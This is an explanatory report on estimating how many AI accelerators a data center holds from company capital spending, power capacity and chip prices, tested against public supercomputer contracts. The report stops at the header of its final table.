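# Estimating how many AI chips a data center holds from its capital spending

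## Capital spending, accelerators and the accounts that record them

The main components of the computers in an AI data center are accelerators, the chips that do the heavy arithmetic of artificial intelligence. Nvidia and AMD sell accelerators called graphics processing units (GPUs), while Google and Amazon have their own designs, the TPU and Trainium. Companies rarely publish how many accelerators they own, but every quarter they publish their capital expenditure, or capex, which is what they spend on assets that last more than a year, such as land, buildings and servers. Outside analysts therefore take a spending figure, estimate how much of it was spent on accelerators at a particular site, and divide by a price per accelerator.

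Epoch AI, a research group that publishes much of the open work on estimating AI chip counts, writes for researchers, policymakers and the public, and advises against using its ownership figures for financial analysis. It studies the stock of chips because that is a key factor in how much AI research the field can do and how many models it can train and run. AI developers rarely disclose their hardware, so Epoch AI often has to estimate it from power capacity and spending.

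Investors are watching for the first returns on the money that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta are putting into AI, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). Those four companies and Oracle accounted for 30% of capital spending by S&P 500 companies in 2025, up from 13% in 2020, and analysts expect their share to reach 52% by 2028 (S&P Global, 2026).

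Governments need chip counts to enforce export controls. The United States restricts exports of leading AI chips to China, but Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in chips with the computing capacity of 300,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 GPUs in 2024 and 2025. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, allegedly held tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it had ordered from Nvidia. Checking such an allegation requires counting the chips on site as well as those ordered. Under an international agreement to limit AI computing, inspectors would similarly need an independent figure to compare with what a company declared.

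### What stands in the building

Accelerators normally arrive inside servers, which also contain ordinary processors (CPUs), memory and power supplies. Some servers hold eight GPUs. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 fills a whole rack with 72 GPUs; a rack is the tall frame that holds servers. The cables and switches that join racks into a cluster are also a substantial expense. Epoch AI notes that computing products bring in 80 to 85% of Nvidia's data center revenue, and networking brings in the rest. The site also includes cooling equipment, transformers and other power equipment, and the building shell.

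The industry usually gives a data center's size in watts. IT power is the electrical capacity for the computing equipment alone, so the whole facility draws more, for cooling and other building loads. An H100 has a rated maximum draw of 700 watts. Epoch AI allows 1,275 watts per GPU for the complete server and multiplies by 1.14 for other computing equipment, which comes to about 1,450 watts. A gigawatt (a billion watts) of IT power would therefore run about 690,000 H100s. Nvidia's newer B300 needs about 2,260 watts by the same method, so a gigawatt would run about 440,000 of them. New York City consumes roughly five gigawatts, according to a comparison in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

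Because chips differ so much, analysts add them up in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the ratio by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has a ratio of about 2.3, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100-equivalents. H100-equivalents measure capacity, so a data center with fewer chips can have a higher total. A gigawatt of IT power would run about 600,000 TPUv7s, fewer than the 690,000 H100s above, but those TPUs would amount to nearly 1.4 million H100-equivalents, or twice the capacity. Dividing spending by the price of a chip gives the number of chips, but estimating their capacity also requires knowing which chips they are.

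### One server in the accounts

Suppose a company orders a server for $600,000 in January, receives it in March, pays for it in May and switches it on in July.

Placing an order doesn't change any of the usual totals. Companies disclose orders separately, as purchase commitments, which can be much larger than current spending. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, compared with $51.4 billion of capex in the preceding three months. Google's commitments also cover energy and inventory, so the figure doesn't show how many servers are on order.

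When the server arrives in March, the company adds its cost to gross property and equipment, which is the original cost of all the physical assets the company still holds. The company has not yet paid, so it also records a debt to its supplier. Cash capex, the money the company has paid for property and equipment, doesn't include the server until the company pays in May. This delay matters for large buyers. Microsoft's unpaid bills for property and equipment grew by about $16 billion in the second half of 2025, according to Epoch AI's reading of its filings.

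From March to July the server counts as construction in progress, an asset on the balance sheet that is not yet in service. This line can include both half-built halls and crated GPUs, so an outsider who sees the total rise cannot tell which grew. Installation takes weeks or months after the hardware arrives, according to Epoch AI, so a company that is expanding quickly will always own some accelerators that are not yet in use.

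Depreciation starts in July, when the company begins spreading the $600,000 expense over the server's useful life. Microsoft and Google both use six years for servers, which makes $100,000 a year in equal instalments. Companies sometimes revise the useful life, which changes the yearly charge but not the equipment. Net property and equipment is the gross figure minus all depreciation to date. The amount the server adds to the net figure shrinks every year and reaches zero after six, but the gross figure includes the full $600,000 until the company scraps or sells the machine.

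The table shows how the server appears in four reported measures, in thousands of dollars. The second column uses Microsoft's definition of capex, which counts equipment on delivery, whether or not Microsoft has paid for it.

| Event | Cash capex | Capex, Microsoft's definition | Gross property and equipment | Net property and equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order, January | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delivery, March | 0 | +600 | +600 | +600 |
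| Payment, May | +600 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Start of service, July | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each of six years in use | 0 | 0 | 0 | −100 |
| Retirement | 0 | 0 | −600 | 0 |

Company-wide gross property and equipment at the end of a period equals the opening balance plus additions minus retirements. That makes it the closest of the four to an inventory of hardware still on hand, but it is measured in dollars spent in different years, at different chip prices.

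Microsoft's accounts show how far the measures can diverge. On March 31, 2026, the company had net property and equipment of $283.2 billion after $111.7 billion of accumulated depreciation, which implies a gross figure of $395.0 billion. Nine months earlier, the net figure was $205.0 billion and accumulated depreciation was $93.7 billion, which implies a gross figure of $298.6 billion. The gross figure therefore rose by $96.3 billion and the net figure by $78.3 billion. Cash capex over the same nine months was $80.1 billion, according to Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q3*. Gross assets grew by $16 billion more than Microsoft paid out, even though any retirement of old equipment would have reduced them. Leases and unpaid deliveries probably explain most of the difference. An analyst who used the largest of these three numbers would estimate 23% more chips than one who used the smallest,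 if their calculations were otherwise identical.

### Leases, and what each company means by capex

A company can also rent its servers, under either a finance lease or an operating lease. A finance lease is close to a purchase on credit, and the company records the asset and a matching debt when the lease begins. An operating lease is closer to ordinary rent, and analysts usually leave it out of capex. Microsoft lists its operating lease assets, $24.4 billion in March 2026, on a separate line below property and equipment.

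Companies count finance leases differently in their capex, as Epoch AI found when it tried to add up the large spenders' figures. Microsoft counts the full value of a new finance lease in the quarter when the lease begins. It also counts equipment that has been delivered but not yet paid for. Meta counts lease principal repayments as it makes them. Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Oracle count only cash purchases. If each company took the same $600,000 server on a finance lease, Microsoft would report $600,000 of capex at once, Meta would spread it over the term of the lease, and Alphabet and Oracle would never report it as capex.

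To get a consistent series, Epoch AI used the quarterly and annual reports that US companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission instead of the totals that executives give on earnings calls. For each company, it added cash payments for property and equipment to the value of assets obtained under new finance leases. Both items carry standardized machine-readable tags in the filings. Epoch AI matched Oracle's fiscal quarters, which end a month off from the other companies' quarters, to the nearest calendar quarter. The combined total for Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle grew by 72% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 66 to 78%.

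The broader measure still excludes operating leases, and it may undercount finance leases at Meta and Oracle. Those two companies do not use the standard tag for new finance leases, so Epoch AI infers theirs from changes in the balance of leased assets. When Epoch AI compared capex with the cash these companies earn, it used cash payments alone, because a company pays little cash on the day it signs a finance lease. The broader measure is better for counting chips, since a leased GPU computes as well as one the company has bought.

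Figures for the latest quarter, July to September 2026, give an idea of the scale. Fitzgerald compiled all of them except Microsoft's quarterly total, which comes from 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), a Chinese financial news report.

| Company | Capex, July–September 2026 | Expected for 2026 | Treatment of finance leases in the quarterly figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $220 billion | Included |
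| Google (Alphabet) | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion | Left out |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $170 billion | New leases included in full |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion | Principal repayments included |

Together the four spent over $210 billion in three months, 84% more than a year earlier, and they expect to spend $720 to $740 billion in 2026. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* puts their 2025 total at $416 billion. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*, which includes Oracle and uses the consistent measure, gives a 2025 total of close to $500 billion.

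These sums use different definitions of capital spending. Amazon's $220 billion is a forecast of cash spending, whereas Microsoft's forecast is on the higher side partly because it includes finance leases, as FactSet (2026) points out. Even a single company's quarter can look quite different under two definitions. Microsoft's capital spending for July to September, including finance leases, was $45.2 billion, 30% more than a year earlier. 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026) reports that Microsoft's cash capex for the same months more than doubled to $39.4 billion. Microsoft attributed the faster growth in cash capex to the delay between receiving equipment and paying for it, and to a smaller share of finance leases. The rise in cash capex therefore does not necessarily mean that hardware deliveries doubled.

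### From a company's total to one site's chips

Even with better definitions, the main difficulty would be that filings describe whole companies and broad classes of assets, while the estimate is for one kind of chip at one site. None of the large cloud companies states how much of its capex goes to AI, let alone to accelerators.

The breakdowns that do exist stop well short of the chip. Google says that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment and 35% on data centers. The 65% has to cover TPUs, Nvidia GPUs, switches, and all the ordinary machines that run search and email. Microsoft says that about three quarters of its capex that quarter went on short-lived assets, up from half a year earlier. These were mainly CPUs and GPUs, according to 陆 (2026), in *微软最新财报出炉*, and the amount reflected higher prices for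 memory and storage. Dearer memory raises the spending on servers without adding a single accelerator. At Amazon even the company total needs trimming first, because it includes warehouses and other retail assets: the cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion, or about 65%. (Fitzgerald's text puts the share at over 73%, which does not fit the two amounts given beside it.)

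It is even harder to tell how much of the spending went to a particular data center. Microsoft added 24 data centers in the quarter before its October 2026 report, and its single capital spending figure of $45.2 billion covers all of them, its older sites, and everything else the company built or bought.

Sometimes the spending on a site is recorded in another company's accounts. Meta owns 20% of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion, and it will start to lease the buildings in 2028 and 2029. Fitzgerald is unsure whether even Meta's 20% will appear in its reported capex. Oracle leases its data centers and says that the "vast majority" of its capex is equipment, so a billion dollars of its capex should buy more accelerators than the same amount spent by a company that also constructs its own buildings. The company that runs its models on the chips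 may rent them and have little capex. Because OpenAI and Anthropic have rented most of the computing power they use, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts what developers use separately from what they own.

To estimate a chip count from a company's filing, an analyst has to supply two fractions that the company does not publish. The site share is the fraction of the company's capital spending that went to the data center being studied. The hardware share is the fraction of that site's cost that went to accelerators, plus their servers and network if the chip price used in the calculation includes them.

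## The calculation, worked for a one-gigawatt data center

Once an analyst has chosen values for the site share and the hardware share, the rest is one line of arithmetic:

accelerators = spending × site share × hardware share ÷ price per accelerator

Spending means capital expenditure, defined the same way throughout and added up over the whole time the company was building and equipping the site. Data centers open in stages over months or years, so one quarter's capex rarely covers a whole site. The site share is one when the spending figure is a budget for that site alone. The price is the average the company paid per accelerator, which can differ a good deal from today's price.

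Suppose a company spends $50 billion over two years and 40% of it, or $20 billion, goes to one site. If servers and networking account for 65% of the site's cost, that hardware cost $13 billion. At $50,000 per accelerator, the site holds 260,000 accelerators. An error in any input changes this estimate. Changing only the hardware share to 60% gives 240,000, and changing only the price to $55,000 gives about 236,000.

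### Which equipment the price covers

Analysts quote the price of an accelerator at three levels. The chip price covers the accelerator alone, the server price adds the rest of the machine, and the cluster price also includes the network between servers and usually storage. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, give server and cluster prices for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs. A very large cloud company pays about $3.1 million for the server rack, or about $43,000 per GPU. The cluster price, including networking, storage and other items, is about $3.9 million, or about $54,000 per GPU. The chip price is harder to determine because Nvidia's customers mostly use these GPUs in complete racks. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in March 2024 that a standalone B200, the GPU in these racks, would cost $30,000 to $40,000, so $35,000 is a reasonable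 middle value.

The hardware share and the price must cover the same equipment. For example, a company might buy 1,000 of these racks, with 72,000 GPUs, and spend $3.9 billion on servers and networking. The table shows how dividing by the wrong price changes the estimated number of GPUs.

| Amount divided | Price per GPU | Estimated GPUs | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking, $3.9 billion | Cluster price, $54,167 | 72,000 | None |
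| Servers and networking, $3.9 billion | Server price, $43,056 | 90,600 | +26% |
| Servers and networking, $3.9 billion | Chip price, $35,000 | 111,400 | +55% |
| GPUs alone, $2.52 billion | Cluster price, $54,167 | 46,500 | −35% |

The overestimates are easier to make than the underestimate. Companies that break down their capex use broad categories, such as Google's "servers and networking equipment", while news reports often quote the price of a single chip. An analyst who divides the spending in such a category by that price, without adjusting either, will count far too many chips.

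### Epoch AI's cost model

When a site's cost is unknown or known only as a total, analysts use a standard cost per gigawatt. Epoch AI uses $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for construction (the facility, land and utility works). The hardware share is therefore 68%, and because it includes networking, it is used with a cluster price. TrendForce's *AI Data Center Capex Breakdown and Future Outlook* (2025) puts servers alone at roughly 60% of capex, a share that is used with a server price.

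The $38 billion is the estimated cost of a hypothetical, typical site owned by a large US cloud company. Epoch AI assumes every server is a GB200 NVL72 and takes the cost of servers and networking from public estimates by SemiAnalysis, the research firm where Patel and Nishball work. It estimates the cost of the building from a construction cost index for the main US markets, adds 7 to 10% for liquid cooling, and then adds the cost of substations, fiber-optic cable and land. It assumes all the electricity comes from the grid, so a site with its own gas turbines would probably cost more. It sets sales tax to zero because most states exempt data center equipment.

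Epoch AI converts a gigawatt into a number of chips by dividing it by the IT power per accelerator. For a B200 in a GB200 rack, it multiplies the chip's rated 1,200 watts by 1.53 to cover the rest of the server, then by the usual 1.14 for other computing equipment. This gives about 2,090 watts, and Epoch AI's more exact figure is 2,080. For the H100, it uses the power capacity and GPU counts that the cloud company CoreWeave published. These give 1,472 watts, slightly more than the roughly 1,450 calculated from the server's specifications.

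The next table divides a gigawatt by each of these figures, and then divides the $26 billion by the number of GPUs.

| | H100 | B200 (GB200 rack) | B300 (GB300 rack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated power of the chip | 700 W | 1,200 W | 1,400 W |
| IT power per GPU | 1,472 W | 2,080 W | 2,258 W |
| GPUs per gigawatt of IT power | 679,000 | 481,000 | 443,000 |
| Implied cluster price | $38,300 | $54,100 | $58,700 |

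The implied B200 price is almost identical to Patel and Nishball's $54,167, but the match is not independent confirmation, because Epoch AI started from SemiAnalysis's prices. The other two prices are extrapolations. Epoch AI applies the same cost per watt to every site, regardless of hardware or opening date, because it finds that the cost of AI chips per watt has barely changed over time. This assumes that a chip that draws 9% more power costs 9% more.

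The assumed flat rate seems too high for H100s bought in August 2025. Patel and Nishball estimate that a server with eight H100s then cost $250,000 with networking and storage, or $31,250 per GPU, compared with the $38,300 that the rate implies. At the lower price, a gigawatt of H100s would need $21 billion of hardware instead of $26 billion, and the whole site would cost $33 billion. A company that spent $38 billion on H100 sites would then own 777,000 H100s, 14% more than the table gives. The flat rate fits earlier purchases better, since the server alone cost about $34,000 per GPU in 2023.

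Epoch AI's work on chip ownership also gives a lower price for the GB200: racks "including networking" typically cost less than $50,000 per GPU. At exactly $50,000, $26 billion would buy 520,000 GPUs, 8% more than the 481,000 in the table, and they would need 1.08 gigawatts. The two prices may cover different equipment. A GB200 rack contains a lot of networking to join its 72 GPUs, and most published prices for the rack alone are below $50,000 per GPU. The $54,100 also covers the switches and cables between racks, as well as storage, which Epoch AI's cost model counts as part of networking.

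### IT power and total power

Announcements of new data centers often give a size in gigawatts without specifying whether it is IT power or total facility power. Epoch AI calculates total power by multiplying IT power by a ratio called peak power usage effectiveness, or peak PUE. It uses 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless it has better information about the site. A B200 that needs 2,080 watts of IT power therefore needs 2,500 to 2,900 watts of total power, and a gigawatt of total power can run 343,000 to 401,000 of them. An analyst who mistook total power for IT power would count 20 to 40% too many chips.

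The same ambiguity affects costs. Epoch AI's $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power corresponds to about $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, because cooling and other overheads use some of the total, leaving less for servers. Dividing a site's $30 billion cost by the $38 billion rate correctly gives 0.79 gigawatts of IT power. Mistaking that result for total power and deducting the overhead again would undercount the chips by about a fifth.

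If the calculation starts from dollars and uses one model throughout, the definition of a gigawatt doesn't affect the result. Epoch AI's model gives 12,700 GB200 GPUs per billion dollars of site cost under either definition, because the cost and the number of chips fall in the same proportion.

### Other estimates for a gigawatt

Bernstein, a brokerage, estimated in 2025 that a gigawatt of data center capacity costs about $35 billion, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). It based this on a cost of $5.9 million per GB200 rack, with $3.4 million for computing hardware and $2.5 million for physical infrastructure. GPUs made up 39% of the total cost, networking 13%, CPUs 3%, storage 1 to 1.5%, and mechanical and electrical systems close to a third.

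Bernstein's gigawatt probably refers to the data center's total power. The $35 billion pays for about 5,930 racks at $5.9 million each, which works out to 169 kilowatts per rack. With Epoch AI's overheads, the GPUs and other server parts in a GB200 rack draw 132 kilowatts, or 78% of the 169. Bernstein also assigned 78% of total power to racks in a later estimate.

On that reading, the two models give nearly the same figure for computing equipment. Bernstein's $35 billion includes $20.2 billion of it, and Epoch AI's $30 billion includes $20.5 billion if split in the same proportions as its $38 billion. Nearly all of the $5 billion gap is therefore in buildings and electrical plant. Part of it may be power generation, since Bernstein includes generators and turbines at about 6% of the total, or $2 billion, while Epoch AI assumes a site that runs on the grid.

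Bernstein's breakdown also gives two prices per GPU. The 5,930 racks hold 427,000 GPUs, so the computing hardware costs $47,000 per GPU, which is under Epoch AI's $50,000 limit. The GPUs alone, at 39% of the total, cost about $32,000 each, which is within Huang's range for a standalone B200.

In June 2026 Bernstein published new figures, which the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) reported in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* (2026). They cover the Vera Rubin NVL72, the successor to the GB200 and GB300 racks. Each rack has 72 Rubin GPUs and draws 220 kilowatts, and Bernstein estimates that it costs $9.1 million. A data center with a gigawatt of total power has room for 3,557 racks, which cost $32.3 billion. The building, land, and mechanical and electrical equipment add another $15 billion, for a total of $47.3 billion. Bernstein's figure for the previous generation, Blackwell, which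 includes the B200 and B300, was now $40.5 billion.

| Cost per gigawatt | Kind of power | Chips | GPUs per gigawatt | GPUs per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $38 billion | IT | GB200 | 481,000 | 12,700 |
| $35 billion (2025) | Total | GB200 | 427,000 | 12,200 |
| $40.5 billion (June 2026) | Total | Blackwell | 427,000 | 10,500 |
| $47.3 billion (June 2026) | Total | Vera Rubin | 256,000 | 5,400 |

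For the GB200, the first two models' counts per dollar differ by only 4%, so the choice between them hardly matters. The chip generation the company bought matters far more. A billion dollars spent on a Vera Rubin site buys about half as many GPUs as a billion spent on a Blackwell site in the same year. The Vera Rubin GPUs are much faster, though, so by Bernstein's figures the same money buys 79% more computing capacity.

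The rule that hardware costs the same per watt also doesn't hold for Vera Rubin. Bernstein's hardware cost works out to about $26 per watt for a GB200 rack in 2025 and $41 per watt for a Vera Rubin rack. An analyst who divided the $47.3 billion by Epoch AI's flat rate would get 1.24 gigawatts of IT power. A Rubin GPU needs about 3,480 watts with the same 1.14 overhead for other computing equipment, so that would be enough for 357,000 GPUs, 40% more than Bernstein's 256,000.

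A second source for the $47 billion is probably not independent of the first. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* attributes the figure to Foxconn, one of the largest makers of servers, but it gives the same 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each. Two separate calculations would be unlikely to agree on both numbers.

### Nvidia's own figures

Nvidia's estimates have been higher than outside ones. On an earnings call in August 2025, the company gave $50 to $60 billion per gigawatt. Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon thought Nvidia was looking ahead to later chip generations, and Bernstein's own estimate for Vera Rubin was close to $50 billion. At an Nvidia conference in Berlin in October 2026, Huang again said that a gigawatt data center might cost $50 billion (中国证券报, *黄仁勋，算了一笔100亿美元的账*, 2026). He used the figure to show what a delay costs the owner,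 and didn't break it down or say whether the gigawatt referred to IT power.

Huang has also estimated Nvidia's part of the cost, which is closer to the figure needed to count chips. In NVIDIA's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held that November, an analyst said he had heard figures from $25 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt and asked which one Nvidia used. Huang answered that Nvidia's part was $20 to $25 billion per gigawatt in the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, about $30 billion for Grace Blackwell, and probably more for Rubin.

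The Hopper figure fits the other evidence. Spread over 679,000 H100s, it comes to $29,000 to $37,000 each, a range that includes Patel and Nishball's cluster price. The Blackwell figure does not fit, because $30 billion spread over 481,000 GPUs comes to $62,000 each for Nvidia's products alone, more than the $54,000 per GPU that Patel and Nishball give for the entire cluster. If Huang meant total power, there would be fewer GPUs and a wider gap. He was speaking in round numbers to investors and may have had the more expensive GB300 in mind. Bernstein preferred to compare its 2025 estimate with remarks by Broadcom and AMD, which put possible sales at $15 to $20 billion per gigawatt.

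### Prices by year and by buyer

Even for one product at one level, the price depends on when the company bought it. SemiAnalysis estimated in May 2023 that a server with eight H100s sold for about $270,000, including $195,000 for the GPUs. By August 2025 the complete server cost about $190,000, less than the GPUs alone cost two years earlier. A billion dollars spent on these servers would have bought 29,600 H100s at the 2023 price and 42,100 at the 2025 price.

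Published prices for the same year also vary. Epoch AI collected estimates for a GB200 rack that range from $2.6 million (HSBC) to $3.5 million (SemiAnalysis, for smaller buyers). A billion dollars buys 27,700 GPUs at the low price and 20,600 at the high one. The prices buyers actually pay rarely become public. Apple reportedly paid $3.7 to $4 million per GB300 rack, or $51,000 to $55,000 per GPU, but it is not a large buyer of AI hardware and may have paid more than large buyers do.

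Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs outside China for $100 billion, an average of $25,000 each. Epoch AI added up the relevant revenue from Nvidia's quarterly reports and got about $126 billion, which suggests an average closer to $30,000. Rounding may explain some of the difference, and some of the revenue may come from other server parts. Both averages mix chip and server prices, because Nvidia sells some GPUs in complete servers and others to companies that build the servers themselves.

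SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers, the handful of largest cloud companies, pay 5 to 10% less for servers than smaller cloud companies that specialize in renting out GPUs. A 10% discount means 11% more chips per dollar (1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11) if the analyst started from the price that small buyers pay. Most analysts start from an average over all buyers, which already includes the discounts, so the increase is smaller.

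Epoch AI works out the correction as follows. Let *d* be the discount and *h* the fraction of the market that belongs to hyperscalers. If small buyers pay the full price, then:

- hyperscaler price = full price × (1 − *d*)
- average price = full price × (1 − *h* × *d*)
- chips per dollar, relative to the average buyer = (1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

Hyperscalers make up about half of Nvidia's market, so *h* is about 0.5. A 5% discount then gives 0.975 ÷ 0.95, or 1.03, and a 10% discount gives 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or 1.06. Epoch AI therefore raises its chip counts for hyperscalers by 3 to 6%. A small buyer gets 2.5 to 5% fewer chips per dollar than the average price suggests. Patel and Nishball's prices need no correction for a hyperscaler because they are already hyperscaler prices.

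These prices don't apply to the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves, which cost less because the outside supplier takes a smaller margin.

### Memory prices in 2026

Memory has always affected the price of accelerators. The H200 is an H100 with 141 gigabytes of fast memory instead of 80. At $10 to $20 per gigabyte, the extra memory costs Nvidia about $1,000. Epoch AI estimates this could raise the selling price by $4,000 if Nvidia kept its usual gross margin of about 75%, since costs are then a quarter of the price and each extra dollar of cost adds four dollars to it.

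Memory became a large part of the cost of a rack during 2026. Bernstein's figure of $9.1 million for a Vera Rubin rack includes $3.2 million of memory and storage, compared with about $2 million at past prices. The price of flash memory, which provides the storage, rose about elevenfold from April 2023 to May 2026. GPUs account for $3.96 million of the rack's cost, at $55,000 each, and networking for about $1.3 million. The remainder is mostly CPUs, cooling and power equipment.

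Bernstein's $55,000 per GPU excludes high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside each GPU, which Bernstein lists separately. Its component figures add up to roughly $9 million only if HBM is counted separately. HBM costs $1.09 million per rack, or $15,000 per GPU, so a chip price that includes it would be about $70,000. An analyst who treated the $55,000 as including HBM, and used a hardware share that did include it, would overcount the GPUs by 27%.

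The HBM figure is also partly a forecast. Bernstein puts the price of HBM at $16.60 per gigabyte in mid-2026 and expects about $53 in 2027, when Vera Rubin ships in large numbers. At the mid-2026 price, the HBM in a rack would cost about $340,000, and the rack would cost $750,000 less. Bernstein expects Nvidia to pass the increase on to customers, but its estimate seems to include the memory without a markup. Nvidia told investors in November 2025 that its input costs were rising and that it was trying to keep its gross margin in the mid-70s, so the rack's price could rise by more than Bernstein estimates.

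Rack prices can go out of date quickly. PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148* reports an earlier estimate of the price to cloud companies, which includes just over $2 million for memory. Bernstein considers the widely quoted figure of around $8 million too low because it uses old memory prices. A company that spent $32.4 billion on racks at $9.1 million each would own 256,000 GPUs, but an analyst using the $7.8 million price would estimate 299,000, or 17% too many.

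A rack's configuration can change too. Bernstein warns that the ordinary memory used by the CPUs may be in short supply, and that Nvidia might ship racks with less of it and let customers add more later. Two companies could then pay quite different amounts for racks with the same 72 GPUs, and one company's spending on a rack could be split across two years.

Higher prices have already raised the cost of Blackwell sites without adding any GPUs. Bernstein estimated the cost per gigawatt at $35 billion in 2025 and $40.5 billion in June 2026. The computing capacity figures in the later estimate imply about 5,930 Blackwell racks per gigawatt, the same number as before, so each gigawatt still holds 427,000 GPUs but costs 16% more. The later estimate may assume the more expensive GB300, so memory may not account for the whole increase. An analyst who applied the 2025 cost per rack to a $40.5 billion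 site would estimate 494,000 GPUs, which is 67,000 too many.

The same adjustment applies to growth rates. If a company's spending on Blackwell sites rose by 30% in a year while the cost per GPU rose by 16%, it bought only 12% more GPUs, since 1.30 ÷ 1.16 is 1.12.

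## Public supercomputers: known price, known count

When a government buys a supercomputer, it usually publishes the contract's value and the number of accelerators. The contract is for one machine at one site, so the site share is one. If an estimate of the count from the contract value is wrong, the error must come from the hardware share or the price.

Four supercomputers provide a test of the estimate. Three mainly use Nvidia's GH200, which combines an H100-generation GPU with a Grace CPU. The fourth uses AMD's MI300A, which also combines a GPU with a CPU.

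### What the four contracts cover

Isambard-AI is Britain's most powerful AI supercomputer. A procurement notice, University of Bristol's *Isambard AI* (2023), puts the contract with the manufacturer Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) at £175.9 million before value-added tax. Besides servers, the price covers storage, the network, software, backup power, five years of support, eventual decommissioning, and the prefabricated modules that serve as the data center. The machine has 5,448 GH200s, according to ITPro's *Inside Isambard-AI*.

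University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs* now describes Isambard-AI as a £225 million facility, £49 million more than the earlier figure of £176 million. Tax at 20% would explain £35 million of that difference, if the university had to pay it. Running costs add £75 million over five years, according to TechFinitive's *UK unveils its AI supercomputer*.

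JUPITER, in the German town of Jülich, belongs to EuroHPC JU, the European Union body that buys supercomputers. The contract for its delivery, installation and maintenance is worth €273 million, according to EuroHPC JU's award notice, *Acquisition, Delivery, Installation and Hardware and Software Maintenance of JUPITER Exascale Supercomputer* (2023). EuroHPC JU's *JUPITER* (2025) gives the count as approximately 24,000 GH200s. The system also has a separate module with only CPUs. The Next Platform's *Peeling The Covers Off Germany’s Exascale “Jupiter” Supercomputer* derived a count of 23,536 GH200s by dividing the number of CPU cores in a June 2025 ranking of supercomputers by the 72 in each Grace CPU. The €500 million that news reports often give as JUPITER's cost includes about six years of operation, according to ParTec (2023), one of the suppliers.

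El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California, runs simulations for the US nuclear weapons program. HPE and AMD won the $600 million deal to build it in 2020, Nellis reported for Reuters. The machine has 44,544 MI300A chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD-powered El Capitan is now the world's fastest supercomputer*, and LLNL counts 44,412 in the nodes (servers) that users can access. The laboratory upgraded the building's power and cooling in a separate project budgeted at $100 million, according to LLNL's *The Road to El Capitan*.

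The newest of the four is Hangang, South Korea's sixth national supercomputer, which begins official service on December 16, 2026. Its operator, KISTI (2025), signed a 382.5 billion won contract with HPE, including 78 billion won for five years of maintenance. Evertiq's *KISTI begins construction of South Korea's 6th National Supercomputer* (2025) converts these amounts to $275 million and $56 million. 박 (2026) confirmed at the launch, in *국내 최대 슈퍼컴퓨터 6호기 가동…고성능 GPU 8496개 장착*, that the machine has 8,496 GPUs, but attributes the whole 382.5 billion won to purchase and installation, overlooking the maintenance. On the same day, 구 (2026) gave the cost as about 450 billion won in *1초에 61경번 연산” 성능 24배↑…슈퍼컴 6호기 ‘한강’ 본격 가동*. That is probably the approved budget, which The Asia Business Daily's *[Exclusive] Supercom 6th Unit to Introduce 8,800 Latest NVIDIA GPUs* puts at 448.3 billion won.

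The table gives each contract's price divided by its number of accelerators, converted to dollars at exchange rates from the time of the contract (about $1.06 to the euro and $1.22 to the pound).

| Machine and contract date | Contract value | Main items besides the computer | Accelerators | Cost per accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, 2020 | $600 million | Joint development with AMD and HPE | 44,544 MI300A | $13,500 |
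| JUPITER, September 2023 | €273 million ($289 million) | Installation, maintenance | About 24,000 GH200 | $12,100 |
| Isambard-AI, October 2023 | £175.9 million ($215 million) | Data center modules, five years of support | 5,448 GH200 | $39,400 |
| Hangang, May 2025 | 382.5 billion won ($275 million) | Five years of maintenance | 8,496, mostly GH200 | $32,400 |

### The blind estimate

An analyst who knows only the contract value, and treats all of it as hardware spending, needs to estimate the share spent on chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives standard factors for converting a chip's price into a cluster's price: 1.64 for the rest of the server, 1.23 for the network between servers, and 0.85 for the discount that large buyers negotiate. The first two imply that accelerators make up about 50% of hardware spending, since 1 ÷ (1.64 × 1.23) is 0.496.

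SemiAnalysis's 2023 estimate of $195,000 for the eight GPUs in an H100 server gives a chip price of $24,375. The cluster price is then:

$24,375 × 1.64 × 1.23 × 0.85 ≈ $41,800

The next table divides each contract's value by this price. It uses the H100 price for El Capitan too, because there is no reliable market price for the MI300A. The last column shows the chip price that would have produced the right count.

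| Machine | Estimated accelerators | True count | Error | Chip price that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
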